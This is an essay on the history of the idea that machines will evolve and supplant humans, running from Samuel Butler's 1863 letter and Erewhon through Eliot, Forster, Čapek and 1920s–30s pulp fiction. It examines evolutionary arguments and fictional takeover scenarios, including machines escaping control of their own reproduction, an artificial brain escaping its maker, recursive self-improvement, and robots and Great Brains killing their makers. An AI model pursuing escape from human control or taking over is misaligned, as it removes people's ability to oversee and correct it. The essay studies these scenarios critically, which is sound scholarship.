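# The idea that machines will evolve and supplant humans, from Samuel Butler to present-day AI risk

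## What it would mean for machines to evolve

The idea that machines will evolve and supplant humans is nearly as old as the modern theory of evolution. In June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, Samuel Butler, a young English sheep farmer in New Zealand, wrote a letter to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. In the letter, titled *Darwin Among the Machines*, Butler asked what sort of creature would be "man's next successor in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were already building it.

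The scientists, novelists, philosophers and engineers who have since taken up the question do not all mean the same thing by "evolve". In everyday speech, a machine evolves whenever somebody improves it. In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich complain that many older predictions relied on little more than this, treating evolution as a climb towards higher intelligence with machines as the next step. Biologists use a narrower definition, and a machine can be checked against it.

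### The three conditions

Biologists and philosophers most often cite the conditions for evolution by natural selection given by the biologist Lewontin (1970) in *The Units of Selection*. Put simply, they are variation (individuals in a population differ), heredity (offspring resemble their parents) and differences in reproduction (some variants leave more offspring than others). When all three hold for a trait, it can be expected to become more or less common from one generation to the next. Lewontin's original wording required reproductive success itself to be heritable. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith, 2007) explains why later versions, including Lewontin's own, require only the trait to be heritable. If tall individuals have more offspring and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller, even if height is no longer an advantage by then.

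Machines vary, and Godfrey-Smith sees no reason to insist that variation be random, so an engineer's deliberate improvement counts as well as a workshop mistake. In machine heredity, the "parent" is the earlier machine whose design a new one repeats, as when a workshop builds this year's loom from last year's drawings with one part altered. A series of machines that descend from one another forms a lineage. Designs also differ in reproduction. Some leave more copies because they sell better or break down less, and a piece of software may leave more because it runs on more kinds of computer. Boudry and Friederich accept that ordinary goods on an open market meet all three conditions, because products differ, most of them derive from earlier products, and the lines that buyers prefer give rise to further lines.

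Copying alone is not enough for machines to evolve. Most computer viruses copy themselves without any change, so Boudry and Friederich count them as marginal cases. One virus may spread further than another, but no new kinds arise. Discarding the worst machines is not enough either. If an owner does this and builds no new ones, the mix of designs changes, but no machine has passed anything on. Godfrey-Smith treats such culling as only one part of evolution.

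The argument depends on repetition, because a small advantage compounds. Suppose a population of machines contains two designs, A and B, and A makes up 1% of it. In every round, A's numbers grow by a factor 10% larger than B's, so the ratio of A to B, which starts at 1 to 99, is multiplied by 1.1. After ten rounds, A makes up about 2.6% of the population, a change an observer could easily overlook. After 50 rounds, the ratio has grown by a factor of 1.1⁵⁰, or about 117, to 117 to 99, and A makes up about 54% of the population. After 100 rounds, A makes up more than 99%.

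B need not shrink while this happens. Scarcity was central to how Darwin reached the theory, but Lewontin points out that the logic doesn't require it. Two strains of bacteria in more broth than they can use will still change in proportion if one divides faster. A difference in speed is enough. In one of Godfrey-Smith's cases, every individual splits into two, but type A does so after one day and type B after two. A's numbers double daily while B's grow by a factor of about 1.41, so A takes over even though no A leaves more offspring than a B. For machines, whose copying times range from years for a ship to moments for a program, copying speed may matter more than any difference in quality.

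Selection cannot spread a type of machine unless copies resemble their originals. Suppose the workshop is so careless that each new machine has a 1% chance of being an A, whatever machine it was meant to copy, and that the workshop retires the old machines after each round. The A machines still leave 10% more copies than the others, but those copies are no more likely to be A than copies of other machines. A's share therefore stays at about 1%, whether the process runs for 50 rounds or 5,000.

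Selection can work with imperfect heredity, but how much error it can tolerate depends on the size of the advantage. Suppose that B always copies accurately but one copy of A in twenty is a B. A's edge of 1.1 falls to 1.1 × 0.95, or 1.045, and A spreads until it reaches about 45% of the population, where the errors cancel any further gain. If one copy in ten is a B, A's edge falls to 0.99, and A dwindles even though it is the better design. This fits Godfrey-Smith's more general point that no fixed degree of likeness between parents and offspring is right for every case. The theory requires offspring to be more like their parents than like individuals picked at random, and even then a steady bias in the copying can cancel the effect of selection.

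The conditions don't require intelligence, intention or living matter. Lewontin's best illustration is a set of experiments by the biologist Sol Spiegelman and colleagues with RNA, a molecule that carries hereditary information but is not itself alive. They put RNA in a test tube with its chemical building blocks and an enzyme that copies it. Occasional copying mistakes produced variants, and the variants that were copied faster took over the mixture. When the experimenters added a substance that hinders copying, the original RNA doubled every 4.1 minutes and a resistant variant every 2.0 minutes. At those rates, the original multiplies about a thousandfold in 41 minutes and the variant more than a millionfold. Without the substance, both doubled once a minute, so the variant had an advantage only when it was present.

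### Who copies and who chooses

The RNA copied itself only with the help of an enzyme that the experimenters supplied. Genes in a living cell also need help to be copied. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Replication and Reproduction* (2001) compares them with a page on a photocopier, because people care about the text but the photocopier does all the copying. Self-copying is therefore a matter of degree, and the heredity condition holds equally well for a machine that builds its own double, one that other machines build, and one that people build by hand.

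A machine design that only people copy stops spreading when people stop copying it. Self-reproducing machines, which make more machines of the same kind either individually or as a group, would not depend on people in this way, though the supply of energy and materials would still limit them. Much of the later argument about machine successors is about how close machines have come to reproducing themselves.

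Whether machines copy themselves is a separate question from who chooses which ones get copied. Cattle reproduce by themselves, but the farmer decides which of them will. This is breeding, or artificial selection, in which people determine which variants reproduce. In natural selection, inherited traits spread because their bearers leave more copies, and nobody chooses the result. Darwin began the *Origin* with breeders, and between deliberate breeding and natural selection he placed what he called unconscious selection, in which people favour certain animals without any plan for the breed. Much of what happens to machines looks like unconscious selection, as when people choose which cars to buy without planning what cars will be like in fifty years.

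According to Godfrey-Smith, the distinction between blind selection and breeding has no theoretical importance within biology, and plenty of selection in the wild already works through preference and choice. Boudry and Friederich agree that breeding satisfies Lewontin's conditions, but they insist on the distinction because it determines which traits result. Blind selection tends to produce creatures that look after themselves. Breeders have produced meek, obedient dogs, largely by killing the aggressive ones or keeping them from mating. They have also produced fighting dogs, so whether a domesticated lineage is safe depends on what the breeder wants.

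Their test of domestication is control over reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated by this test, since most of them choose their own mates, and an animal that escapes human control and breeds freely has gone feral. The same test is relevant to selection arguments about machines, which hold that machines will come to have whatever traits help them spread, whether or not people want those traits. The less control people have over which machines multiply, the stronger such an argument is. For Butler, usefulness to people played the role among machines that natural selection plays in nature, so his machines are at first more like domesticated animals than wild ones.

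### Machines making machines, and boats that engender

Nobody could ask Butler's question until two ideas had been combined. The older idea, that machines can make other machines, came from the factories. Early in the nineteenth century the theologian William Paley had imagined a watch that produces other watches, as part of an argument about God. By the 1840s visitors could see something like it for themselves. Benjamin Disraeli, the novelist and future prime minister, went to Manchester in 1843, according to The Victorian Web, and the next year he sent the hero of his novel *Coningsby* there to marvel at the mills. The narrator asks why one should deny that a machine lives, when it breathes and moves, and adds that "the mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines".

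That spectacle is not yet evolution. A lathe that turns parts for looms has no offspring in the biologist's sense, because looms do not resemble lathes. Darwin supplied the missing idea, descent, in 1859. Others had already proposed that species change. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Darwin (1809–1882)* summarises his argument that a common ancestor for all organisms, together with modification by natural selection, would explain a wide range of facts at once. Years earlier, not long after his voyage on the *Beagle*, Darwin had attended one of Charles Babbage's London parties and watched a demonstration of Babbage's calculating machine. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a chapter of the computer scientists Tim Taylor and Alan Dorin's history of self-reproducing machines, describes the encounter.

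They also identify what is perhaps the first published comparison between the evolution of species and that of technology. The American botanist Asa Gray, a friend of Darwin's, made it in *Darwin on the Origin of Species*, his review of the *Origin* for the *Atlantic Monthly* in July 1860, less than a year after the book appeared. Gray called it a homely illustration. People fit a new rig or rudder to an old boat, which corresponds to variation. "If boats could engender," Gray wrote, the variations would pass down as they do in domestic cattle. Old boats wear out or sink, and people pick the best sorts for each use and improve them further. In time the first boat gives way to the scow, the skiff and the sloop, while the forms in between fall out of use and become extinct species. Gray called this process "natural selection".

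The selection of boats is mostly breeding rather than natural selection, because people do most of the choosing, although shipwrecks do some of the sorting in Gray's example. Gray assumed that boats lack heredity because they do not give birth. But when a builder copies a hull that sailed well last year, the new boat resembles the old one more than it resembles boats in general, which is all the heredity that evolution requires. Boats would need to reproduce themselves only to evolve without boatbuilders.

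Gray also saw a limit to the comparison. When steam arrived, he observed, the sensible course was to build a new vessel on a modified plan instead of adding an engine to the old one, which seemed to him more like the separate creation of a species than descent. This suited him, because he wanted to leave room for both separate creation and descent. Boudry and Friederich raise a similar difficulty about AI. Engineers make large leaps and borrow freely from one another's products, so lines of descent mix and small inherited differences matter less. This is a fair objection to any account that treats machines as if they evolved just as organisms do, but it shows only that design shapes machines alongside selection.

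Even if machines do evolve, it does not follow that they will supplant anyone. The sloop displaced older boats, not sailors. To get from changing machines to the displacement of humans, an author has to add something: that machines and people compete for the same scarce things, say, or that people come to depend on machines they cannot control. Taylor and Dorin (2018), in *Past Visions of Artificial Futures*, surveyed what writers from the 1860s to the 1950s added. Takeover by machines was the most prominent theme, but they also found partnership, bodies enhanced by machinery, and bodies that waste away because machines do everything. Down to the present the idea has taken roughly seven forms, which overlap:

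- Machines are rivals, a new race that people are raising to rule over them.
- Machines are the continuation of humanity, heirs that will carry on its work or its minds in more durable bodies.
- Self-reproducing machines that grow more complex are a provable possibility, as the mathematician John von Neumann showed in the late 1940s.
- Machines that learn may escape the purposes of the people who built them, even if they never reproduce.
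- Technology already evolves as a whole, and it does so through people, who do its reproducing for it.
- Ideas and machines are new replicators, things that multiply according to how well their own features get them copied, whoever benefits.
- People will drift into dependence on machines by steps that each seem reasonable, until they can no longer afford to switch them off.

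## The Victorian argument that machines are humanity's successors

Butler understood natural selection before he applied it to machines. In December 1862, six months before *Darwin Among the Machines*, he published a dialogue about the *Origin* in the same newspaper (reprinted in the posthumous collection *Canterbury Pieces*, 1914). One speaker explains the theory with the cats that settlers had brought to New Zealand. The cats multiply while there are birds to eat. When the birds run short, famine kills the weaker and less cunning cats, and the breed slowly improves, as a flock of sheep does when the farmer culls it carefully. Darwin sent the dialogue to a magazine editor, recommending it for "so clear and accurate a view" of the theory. So when Butler wrote in 1863 that "subservience to the use of man" had done for machines what natural selection did for animals, he knew he was replacing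 nature with human choice.

### The argument of 1863

Butler signed the letter to The Press "Cellarius" and filled it with jokes, but underneath them is an argument in six steps:

1. Machines improve much faster than plants and animals. Butler starts from the lever, which he treats as the ancestor of all machinery, and ends with the engines of the *Great Eastern*, the largest steamship of the day.
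2. People keep giving machines more power to regulate themselves and act by themselves. This power will be to machines what intellect has been to humans.
3. People feed machines, repair them and make new ones, and every day more people spend their working lives doing so.
4. In time machines will surpass humans in power and in self-control, and humans will be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans.
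5. Machines will treat humans kindly, because they will still need them.
6. People should destroy every machine now. If they cannot, they are slaves already.

No machine in the letter rebels or disobeys an order. Butler's example of change among machines is the pocket watch, a descendant of the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century. He suggests that if everyone comes to use watches, clocks may go extinct as the early reptiles did. The people who buy watches do the selecting, and it does them no obvious harm. Such selection could even make machines more obedient, as breeders often do with animals. But Butler argues that machines gain a hold on people by being useful, because people build more of them and then somebody has to stoke and mend them all.

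Butler expects machines to treat people kindly because machines will depend on people too. People look after their cattle and sheep because they would suffer badly without them. If every animal in Britain died and foreign trade stopped at the same time, he argues, the loss of human life would be terrible. Machines would be at least as badly off without people, who fuel and repair them, help them reproduce and turn worn-out ones into new machines. Machines also cannot eat people the way people eat sheep. Butler concludes that humans will probably be better off as domestic animals than in their present wild state.

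Butler's letter is inconsistent about whether machines will always need people to reproduce. He first promises that the delivery of young machines "will remain always in our hands". A few sentences later he allows that machines may eventually develop reproductive organs of their own, since people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines". If that happened, people would have removed one of the machines' main reasons for needing them.

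Butler's call for war follows a promise of kind treatment, so it makes sense only if being ruled is bad in itself, however well the rulers behave. He also wrongly counts a refusal to destroy the machines as proof of enslavement, which means nobody who disagrees with him can produce evidence against him. People might keep their machines because they like them and still be able to give them up.

### What *Erewhon* added

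Butler enlarged the letter twice. The first version, *The Mechanical Creation*, appeared in July 1865 in the *Reasoner*, a London paper. The second became three chapters of *Erewhon*, a satirical novel that came out at the end of March 1872 and sold its first edition in about three weeks. Its narrator finds a hidden country whose people are horrified by his watch. They destroyed their modern machinery long ago, persuaded by a philosopher's treatise, "The Book of the Machines", which the narrator quotes at length.

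The treatise begins by observing that anyone who had seen the earth when it was a hot, lifeless ball would have said that nothing conscious could ever come of it. The philosopher infers that machines may become conscious even though they are not conscious now. Atmore (2014), in *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'*, objects that this denies the uniformity of nature, on which science relies. This objection seems too strong, because constant laws can produce new things, and on Darwin's account they produced every species there is. The philosopher's argument shows that conscious machines are hard to rule out, but it gives no reason to expect them.

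The treatise then makes a much better case that machines reproduce than Butler's 1863 joke about steam engines courting. The Erewhonian philosopher points out that few machines are made without the help of other machines. Steam engines do not make other steam engines, but various machines make the parts and a further process puts them together, so the industry as a whole reproduces. Similarly, many ants never breed, but their colony still reproduces. Red clover has a reproductive system even though it needs bumblebees to carry its pollen. The bee is part of that system, and people could be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same sense.

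Comparing machines to clover, which relies on bees to reproduce, answers the objection that a lathe has no offspring resembling itself. A lathe doesn't make lathes, but a well-equipped engineering works can make most of the equipment for another works like it. The bee seeks nectar and has no interest in the clover's descendants, just as a manufacturer seeks profit. But the bee cannot alter the design of the next clover plant, which is in the pollen and the ovule, whereas an engineer can change or burn the drawings for the next engine. Clover that relies on bumblebees also dies out if they do, so the analogy explains how machines might evolve while they depend on people, but not how they could stop depending on them.

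People keep improving machines for profit. The philosopher observes that they spend enormous labour on making machines "breed better and better" because they believe it serves their interests. Anyone who stops falls behind competitors who carry on. People still choose which machines to build, but competition punishes some of those choices. Manufacturers can therefore collectively fill the world with machines even if none of them wants that result.

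The philosopher also doubts that people want what is in their interest. Machines, he complains, have "preyed upon man's grovelling preference for his material over his spiritual interests". In the 1863 letter, machines were selected for their usefulness. Here, a machine can spread because it satisfies a craving, whatever it does to the person who has the craving. Atmore puts this argument from parasitism close to the centre of the Erewhonian case. In this argument, machines began like the small organisms that live in human bodies, some of which people cannot live without. The philosopher reckons that people deprived of machines would now be extinct in six weeks. He calls the stokers, colliers, coal merchants and ships' crews who keep engines fuelled an army of servants.

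This also repairs the last step of the 1863 argument. Steam has allowed the population to grow, so taking it away would leave people worse off than before they had it, as if their numbers had suddenly doubled with no more food. Stopping would therefore do more harm with each passing year, while the change is too gradual to provoke resistance at any particular moment. This claim can be tested, unlike the claim that reluctance proves slavery. If a society gave up an important machine and got by, that would be evidence against it.

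In the novel, Butler also reassigned the kindness argument to people who are ready to accept domestication, and who add that nobody need worry as long as humans remain profitable to the machines. The philosopher doesn't dispute their forecast. He replies that the thought of being surpassed by his descendants horrifies him as much as the thought that even one of his ancestors was not human. By 1872, Darwin had already argued that many of our ancestors were not human. The philosopher's only answer to the kindness argument is therefore a prejudice that Darwin had undermined, and it is hard to believe that Butler didn't notice.

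A second Erewhonian writer defends machines as extra limbs, a view Butler had tried out in an 1865 article, *Lucubratio Ebria*. This writer's one fear is that machines will ruin the human body by making the strong and the weak so nearly equal that competition between people slackens. Inherited weaknesses would then spread, until the body might become "purely rudimentary". Machines could cause this without evolving or ruling anyone, because they would only need to ease selection on humans. The reasoning is plausible, since cave fish lost their eyes over many generations in the dark, where good eyesight no longer helped them. But that took a very long time, and a few centuries of steam power would have little visible effect on the human body.

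### Whether Butler meant it

Some reviewers had taken the chapters on machines in *Erewhon* as mockery of the *Origin*, and on 11 May 1872 Butler wrote to Darwin to explain himself (*From Samuel Butler 11 May 1872*, Darwin Correspondence Project). He called the theory that machines are about to supplant the human race "obviously absurd". He wrote that he had first developed it for fun, "without a particle of serious meaning", and had put it into *Erewhon* to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd proposition plausible.

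Samuel Butler told Darwin that his real target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler compared God's government in the Bible with the workings of nature and argued that both had the same author. He had kept quiet about this partly because the novel was already heretical enough, and partly because explaining would have spoiled the effect. In a preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, he repeated the denial and hinted at the target without naming it. According to the letter's editors, Darwin had used a quotation from the *Analogy* at the front of the second edition of the *Origin*.

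Butler was apologising to Darwin and had reason to make light of the theory, so the letter alone doesn't settle whether he believed it. His other writing supports the letter, though. In *Lucubratio Ebria* he had called it a mistake to expect the machines to triumph, and in a preface of 1901 he traced a theory he thought "quite sound" back to that article and its view of machines as limbs. Yet he kept returning to the joke for nine years, improving the argument each time. He probably never believed the prediction, but he seems to have thought its premises, especially the ones about dependence, were worth considerable effort.

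*Babbage Meets Darwin* reports a long-running dispute over whether Butler meant to support Darwin's theory or criticise it, and finds him torn. Atmore thinks *Erewhon* is less hostile to Darwin than most readers suppose, and that its main target is careless reasoning by analogy, including Darwin's own comparison of breeding with natural selection. Critical Posthumanism's entry *Butler Samuel* notes that the enemy and the defender of machines in *Erewhon* both think humans should be in charge of them. Beneath this agreement it finds a less comfortable idea, that people and their tools shape each other. A printed copy of the 1863 *Press* article survives among Darwin's papers at Cambridge.

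Readers can still test the argument. Whether machines improve faster than organisms, and whether they can yet reproduce without help, are questions of fact that don't depend on whether Butler was serious. His confession even helps readers find the trick. The first three steps of the 1863 argument rest mostly on things a visitor to a factory could see, but the forecast that humans will become domestic animals, and the promise of kindness, rest on a comparison with horses, dogs and cattle.

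An analogy like that is only as strong as the reason for thinking the two cases are alike in the relevant way. Butler's own description of the machines weakens this one. He gives them "a spirit that knows no wants", yet he expects them to be kind to people because they need people. A steam engine needs coal in the sense that it stops without it, but that doesn't mean it will do anything to keep its stoker alive. To do that, it would need some tendency to preserve itself, and Butler never explains in the letter where that tendency would come from.

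### Marshall's machine of wheels and bands

Alfred Marshall supplied a possible answer in Cambridge a few years later. Marshall, who would become one of the founders of neoclassical economics, was then a young fellow of St John's College and wanted to know how much of the mind a mechanism could explain. In about 1867 he wrote a paper, "Ye Machine", for a university discussion society later called the Grote Club. Few people heard it, and it remained unpublished until 1994. *Babbage Meets Darwin* quotes its main passages.

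Marshall imagined a machine with sensors, moving parts and a brain made of many wheels. When two wheels turn at the same time, the machine links them with a light, loose band. After that, turning one wheel tends to turn the other, though the band slips if something resists. The band tightens each time the two wheels turn together again. Suppose one wheel turns when the machine touches something hot and another turns when it draws back its arm. After a few burns, the first wheel will turn the second by itself, and the machine will draw back its arm. This is a form of associative learning, as psychologists now call it. Marshall also described how the results of the machine's actions could train it, and he added a second layer of circuitry, the "Cerebrum", with which it could run through a series of future events before acting.

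Marshall then supposed that the machine, like Paley's watch, might make others like itself, and that accidents would make the descendants differ slightly. Those best suited to their surroundings would find fuel most easily and stay active longest. Natural selection, he wrote, "would thus be in full operation". His account meets Lewontin's conditions if we also assume that machines that run longer make more copies. If each new machine also started with its parent's bands already tight, it would inherit what the parent had learned. Biologists call this passing on of improvements acquired during a lifetime Lamarckian inheritance. It is rare in organisms, but nothing in the machine's design rules it out.

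So Marshall's machines would acquire a tendency to keep themselves going, because the ones without it would run out of fuel. He thought that selection might also help them to cooperate, to communicate ideas, and even to develop strong sympathy and a moral character. Later writers expected the same mechanism to produce ruthless machines. Marshall was thinking about minds in general rather than about the human future, and the quoted passages don't describe machines taking people's jobs or, as in Butler's forecast, supplanting humanity.

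### Eliot's unconscious successors

In *Shadows of the Coming Race* (1879), George Eliot brought back the idea that machines would displace humans. The short chapter, from her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such*, is an argument between the gloomy narrator and a cheerful friend called Trost. Butler thought that Eliot had "cribbed" *Erewhon*. According to *Babbage Meets Darwin*, she could easily have arrived at the idea independently, since she had read the *Origin* within days of its publication and knew both Darwin and the evolutionist Herbert Spencer.

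The chapter begins with Trost consoling the narrator, who is depressed by the sight of people in disagreeable jobs, that machinery will soon do all such work. The narrator wonders where this will stop. A machine at the Bank of England already weighs gold sovereigns one at a time and rejects the light ones. The narrator has also heard of a machine that draws correct conclusions, which will doubtless be improved until it can find true premises too. Much skilled work consists of judgements like these, and the narrator suspects that many people do it badly. On this view, the human race is building machinery that will eventually throw it "fatally out of work".

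Trost first replies that machines need people to build, feed and read them: "When we cease, they cease." Butler had also noted this dependence, but he used it to predict how machines would treat people, while Trost uses it to argue that machines cannot take over. The narrator turns Trost's optimism against him, arguing that if machines need less attention as they improve, one may eventually find its own materials, repair itself and reproduce by splitting or budding, whether by design or as a result that nobody foresaw. Trost's second reply is that the new instruments will create more thinking than they save, enough to occupy better minds than the narrator's for ages. This assumes that people will remain the better thinkers, which is the point in dispute.

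The narrator predicts that natural selection "must drive men altogether out of the field", but in the story, competition with self-reproducing machines only completes a decline caused mainly by the loss of useful work. By the time any machine reproduces, idleness has left most people feeble and their children few and sickly, while the clever minority have worn out their nerves trying to keep up.

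Eliot's machine successors also differ from Butler's in having no inner life. The narrator imagines a planet on which machines carry on everything that people now do with language, including "mute orations, mute rhapsodies, mute discussions", with no consciousness there "even to enjoy the silence". This draws on a theory, debated at the time, that consciousness accompanies the workings of the body without affecting them, as what the narrator calls an "idle parasite". If the theory is right, selection would not favour conscious machines, but if consciousness helps a creature to act well, the most successful machines might need it. Eliot doesn't try to settle which is true. Asked whose premises these are, the narrator says that nobody really holds them, and compares them to walking on one's head for a show.

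### What selects when people stop

Butler, Marshall and Eliot all imagine machines that reproduce. If two steam engines could produce offspring, people would no longer need to build steam engines, but an owner could still breed them like livestock, scrapping the offspring that burned too much coal. Natural selection would replace breeding only if people also lost control of which machines multiply.

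If people stopped choosing which machines reproduce, that would affect what kind of successor humanity got. Suppose half of a population of self-reproducing machines inherits a habit of using fuel to help people, and that this makes their numbers grow by a factor 5% smaller each round than the others'. While people choose, they can favour the helpful half. If they stop, the ratio of helpful machines to the rest falls to 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006, after 100 rounds, and the habit nearly disappears. It would survive only if people gave the machines something in return that made up for the fuel.

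In *Erewhon* the machines "war eternally" among themselves, but people do most of the fighting for them, and Butler doesn't describe how machines would compete without people. Eliot defines the fittest as the groups of movements that persist and absorb others most readily, but doesn't say what traits a machine would need to persist. Marshall is more specific, since his machines survive only if they find fuel. But he starts with machines that no one is breeding, so he cannot explain how a domesticated line would escape its breeders.

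## Machine successors in fiction from 1909 to the 1930s

In the early twentieth century, novelists and playwrights imagined several ways machines could escape human control, and a few ways they could displace people even while obeying every order. These writers made surprisingly little use of natural selection.

### Forster's failing repair system

In E. M. Forster's *The Machine Stops* (1909), humanity lives underground, each person alone in a small room where buttons summon food, music, a bath, a bed and the faces of friends. One worldwide Machine supplies everything. It never rebels, and it doesn't have to surpass people to be dangerous, because they can no longer live without it. Forster acknowledged Butler's influence, according to Taylor and Dorin's *Rise of the Self-Replicators* (2020).

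In E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), the people who tend the Machine each know one part of it, and nobody alive understands the whole. A Mending Apparatus, itself part of the Machine, does the repairs. Such a system can hold off decay as long as it mends faults faster than they appear. Suppose 100 faults appear each week and it can mend 120. No backlog builds up, and users notice nothing. If wear cuts its capacity to 90, ten faults a week go unmended. Some of those will be in the repair system, so its capacity falls further and the backlog grows faster.

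The decline in the story is gradual at first. The music develops gasping noises, the artificial fruit goes mouldy and the bathwater stinks. People complain to a committee, which promises to pass the complaints on, and they eventually get used to each defect. Then beds all over the world fail to appear, and the committee admits that the Mending Apparatus itself needs repair. Somebody asks the inhabitants of Sumatra to learn how the central power station works, but it is in France. In the end communications fail, then light and air, and the underground population dies. Kuno, the story's one rebel, says that people are still living on the surface, where everyone believed the air was deadly.

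Societies that rely on complicated equipment usually have specialists who can fix it, because it keeps breaking. But the Machine's repair system worked well for generations, so people got no practice at mending it. This is part of the reason nobody can cope when it fails.

In Forster's story, officials examine every infant and destroy those likely to grow up strong, since strong people would be unhappy in small rooms. Kuno, who is strong enough to climb to the surface, asks to become a father and is refused. A writer in *Erewhon* feared that machines would weaken the body by easing natural selection, which would take a very long time. Forster's officials breed for weakness deliberately, which would be much faster. Butler's forecast that humans would become domestic animals has come true in the story, except that the breeders are other humans, acting for what they take to be the Machine's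 good.

### Čapek's cheap workers and their missing formula

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, written in 1920 (1923 in English), introduced the word "robot" into English. In the play, people lose their place to cheaper labour. The robots are made of artificial flesh in an island factory, with only the features that contribute to work.

Busman, the business manager, says that a robot sells for $150, down from $10,000 fifteen years earlier, and that its labour costs three-quarters of a cent an hour, including food. The factory's engineer estimates that one robot replaces two and a half workers, so a human would have to work for 0.3 cents an hour to compete. With bread at two cents a pound, a ten-hour day at that wage would buy a pound and a half of bread. Busman says that any factory that does not buy robots at once will go out of business, so owners have to replace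 their workers. Butler had seen that manufacturers who stop improving their machines lose to competitors, and Eliot had imagined mass unemployment, but neither had calculated the wage at which a human could compete with a machine.

Domin, the general manager, expects goods to become almost free, giving everyone the leisure to perfect themselves. Ten years later, workers in America have smashed robots, people have armed the robots against the workers, and governments have used robots as soldiers in many wars. Humans have stopped having children. Nobody knows why, though the physiologist Dr Gall suspects it has to do with people having become superfluous. Universities petition for limits on robot production, but the shareholders refuse, and governments and manufacturers order more robots.

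When the robots revolt, Gall blames himself. Three years earlier he had secretly redesigned a few hundred of them to be more irritable and more human, because Domin's wife, Helena, hoped that they would then hate people less. Busman replies that only one robot in a million was altered, and blames the sheer number of robots, which he says was set by demand. Both explanations have some merit. One of Gall's altered robots, Radius, leads the attack, which might not have happened without such leaders. But if births had stopped for good, humanity had at most a lifetime left anyway.

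Čapek also suggests why a machine might try to preserve itself, which Butler's letter never explained. The early robots are indifferent to their own destruction. They also break their fingers by putting their hands into machinery, so Gall sets out to give them a sense of pain to protect them from damage. By the second act, Radius's heart races when Gall describes the mill where the factory grinds up faulty robots. Selection would have given Marshall's machines a tendency to keep going, but Čapek's play suggests that an engineer could build in the same tendency for ordinary commercial reasons, long before anybody lost control of the machines.

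The robots do nearly all the work of making robots, but they lack the recipe for their living material, which exists only in a manuscript that Domin keeps in a strongbox. The manuscript does for robots what genes do for animals, so people control the robots' heredity. Destroying rebellious robots in the mill doesn't make the next batch tamer, because each batch is made from the recipe rather than bred from the survivors.

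Taylor and Dorin find that, of the early works they survey, only Čapek's engages significantly with human control over robots' reproduction. That control drives the plot. Domin plans to escape by ship with the manuscript and wait for the robots to beg for it. He also wants a factory in every country, each making robots of a different colour and language, so that they will hate one another and never unite. After the robots seize the ship, Busman proposes to trade the manuscript for safe passage. But Helena burned both copies that morning, hoping to shut down the factory because children were no longer being born. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do.

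In *R.U.R.*, humans have complete control over robot reproduction, but this doesn't save them. The robots attack without realising that they cannot replace themselves, and find out only afterwards, when their machines produce shapeless lumps. Within a year eight million robots have died, and the rest have at most twenty years to live. The threat of having no descendants can deter a group only if its members know about it and care. Limiting production before robots outnumbered people a thousand to one would have worked better, but the people who could have done so were profiting from robots or using them to fight wars.

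In the last scene Alquist finds two robots in love and sends them away as a new Adam and Eve. That gives humanity heirs of a kind, though Čapek doesn't explain how sterile robots will have children.

### Machines that design their offspring

In the 1920s cheap American fiction magazines began publishing stories on the subject. One of them, *Weird Tales*, published "Automata" by the British writer S. Fowler Wright in 1929. As Taylor and Dorin describe it, machines improve faster and faster until they no longer need people to service them. They then reproduce and design their own offspring, and humanity dies out. Like Butler in 1863, Wright thought only a drastic remedy could have prevented this. His was a war terrible enough to destroy the world's machinery.

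Self-design was a new idea, and it changes the argument because it could let machines improve faster than natural selection would. Under natural selection, a better design takes many generations to spread, but a machine that could recognise a better design would build all its offspring that way. It could also make large changes in one step. If each new machine is a better designer than the last, the result is what later writers call recursive self-improvement, and some have tried to model how fast it could go.

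Selection preserves whatever traits spread, but machines that design their own successors can preserve the traits they value, if they design accurately. Machines that want to help people could therefore build successors that want the same, so we can't tell from self-design alone whether people will survive.

John W. Campbell, an influential American writer and editor, used the idea of machine successors in two stories with friendly machines. In "The Last Evolution" (1932), people and machines live together peacefully, with human creativity complementing machine logic. Then invaders arrive from another solar system. The machines design a superintelligent machine to fight them, further rounds of design follow, and the last machine in the series defeats the invaders. By then it is the only survivor on Earth. Humans were not killed by their own machines, and two of the last humans take comfort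 in regarding the machines as their children.

Campbell's "The Machine" (1935) is set on another planet, where a human-like race asks a thinking machine to build better versions of itself. The improved machine meets all their basic needs. The people lose their intelligence, manners and ability to look after themselves, and they worship the machine as a god. The machine concludes that its presence is harming them and leaves. These people are as helpless as Forster's, but they get a chance to recover because their machine cares more about their independence than their comfort. It stays in charge until it leaves, since it makes even this decision for them.

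A machine that designs others may also need to control them. *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators* (Taylor, 2023) describes Edmond Hamilton's "The Metal Giants" (1926), in which an artificial brain escapes from the professor who built it and makes giant robots to attack nearby towns. Having learned from its maker's mistake, the brain gives the giants some intelligence, but not enough to revolt.

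Olaf Stapledon's novel *Last and First Men* (1930) follows a long succession of human species into the far future. The Third Men, who are skilled at manipulating living things, grow enormous brains from human cells and keep them alive with machinery. These Great Brains come to dominate their makers and eventually kill nearly all of them. They then find intellect too limited without a normal body, so they design the Fifth Men, who have bodies, to succeed them. The Great Brains are only partly machines, but they choose to create a successor more human than themselves.

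### What happened to selection

| Work | Cause of change | Who controls reproduction | Fate of humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forster, *The Machine Stops* (1909) | Total dependence, then failure of the repair system | Officials control human births; the Machine repairs itself but has no offspring | Those underground die; others survive on the surface |
| Čapek, *R.U.R.* (1920) | Cheap labour, then a design change and revolt | People, until the formula burns | One man survives, with two robots as heirs |
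| Wright, "Automata" (1929) | Machines design their offspring | Machines | Extinction |
| Stapledon, *Last and First Men* (1930) | Artificial brains overpower their makers | The makers, then the brains | Near-extermination, then a new human species |
| Campbell, "The Last Evolution" (1932) | Alien invasion and rapid self-design | Machines | Extinction, caused by the invaders |
| Campbell, "The Machine" (1935) | Care that makes people helpless | The machine | A chance to become independent again |

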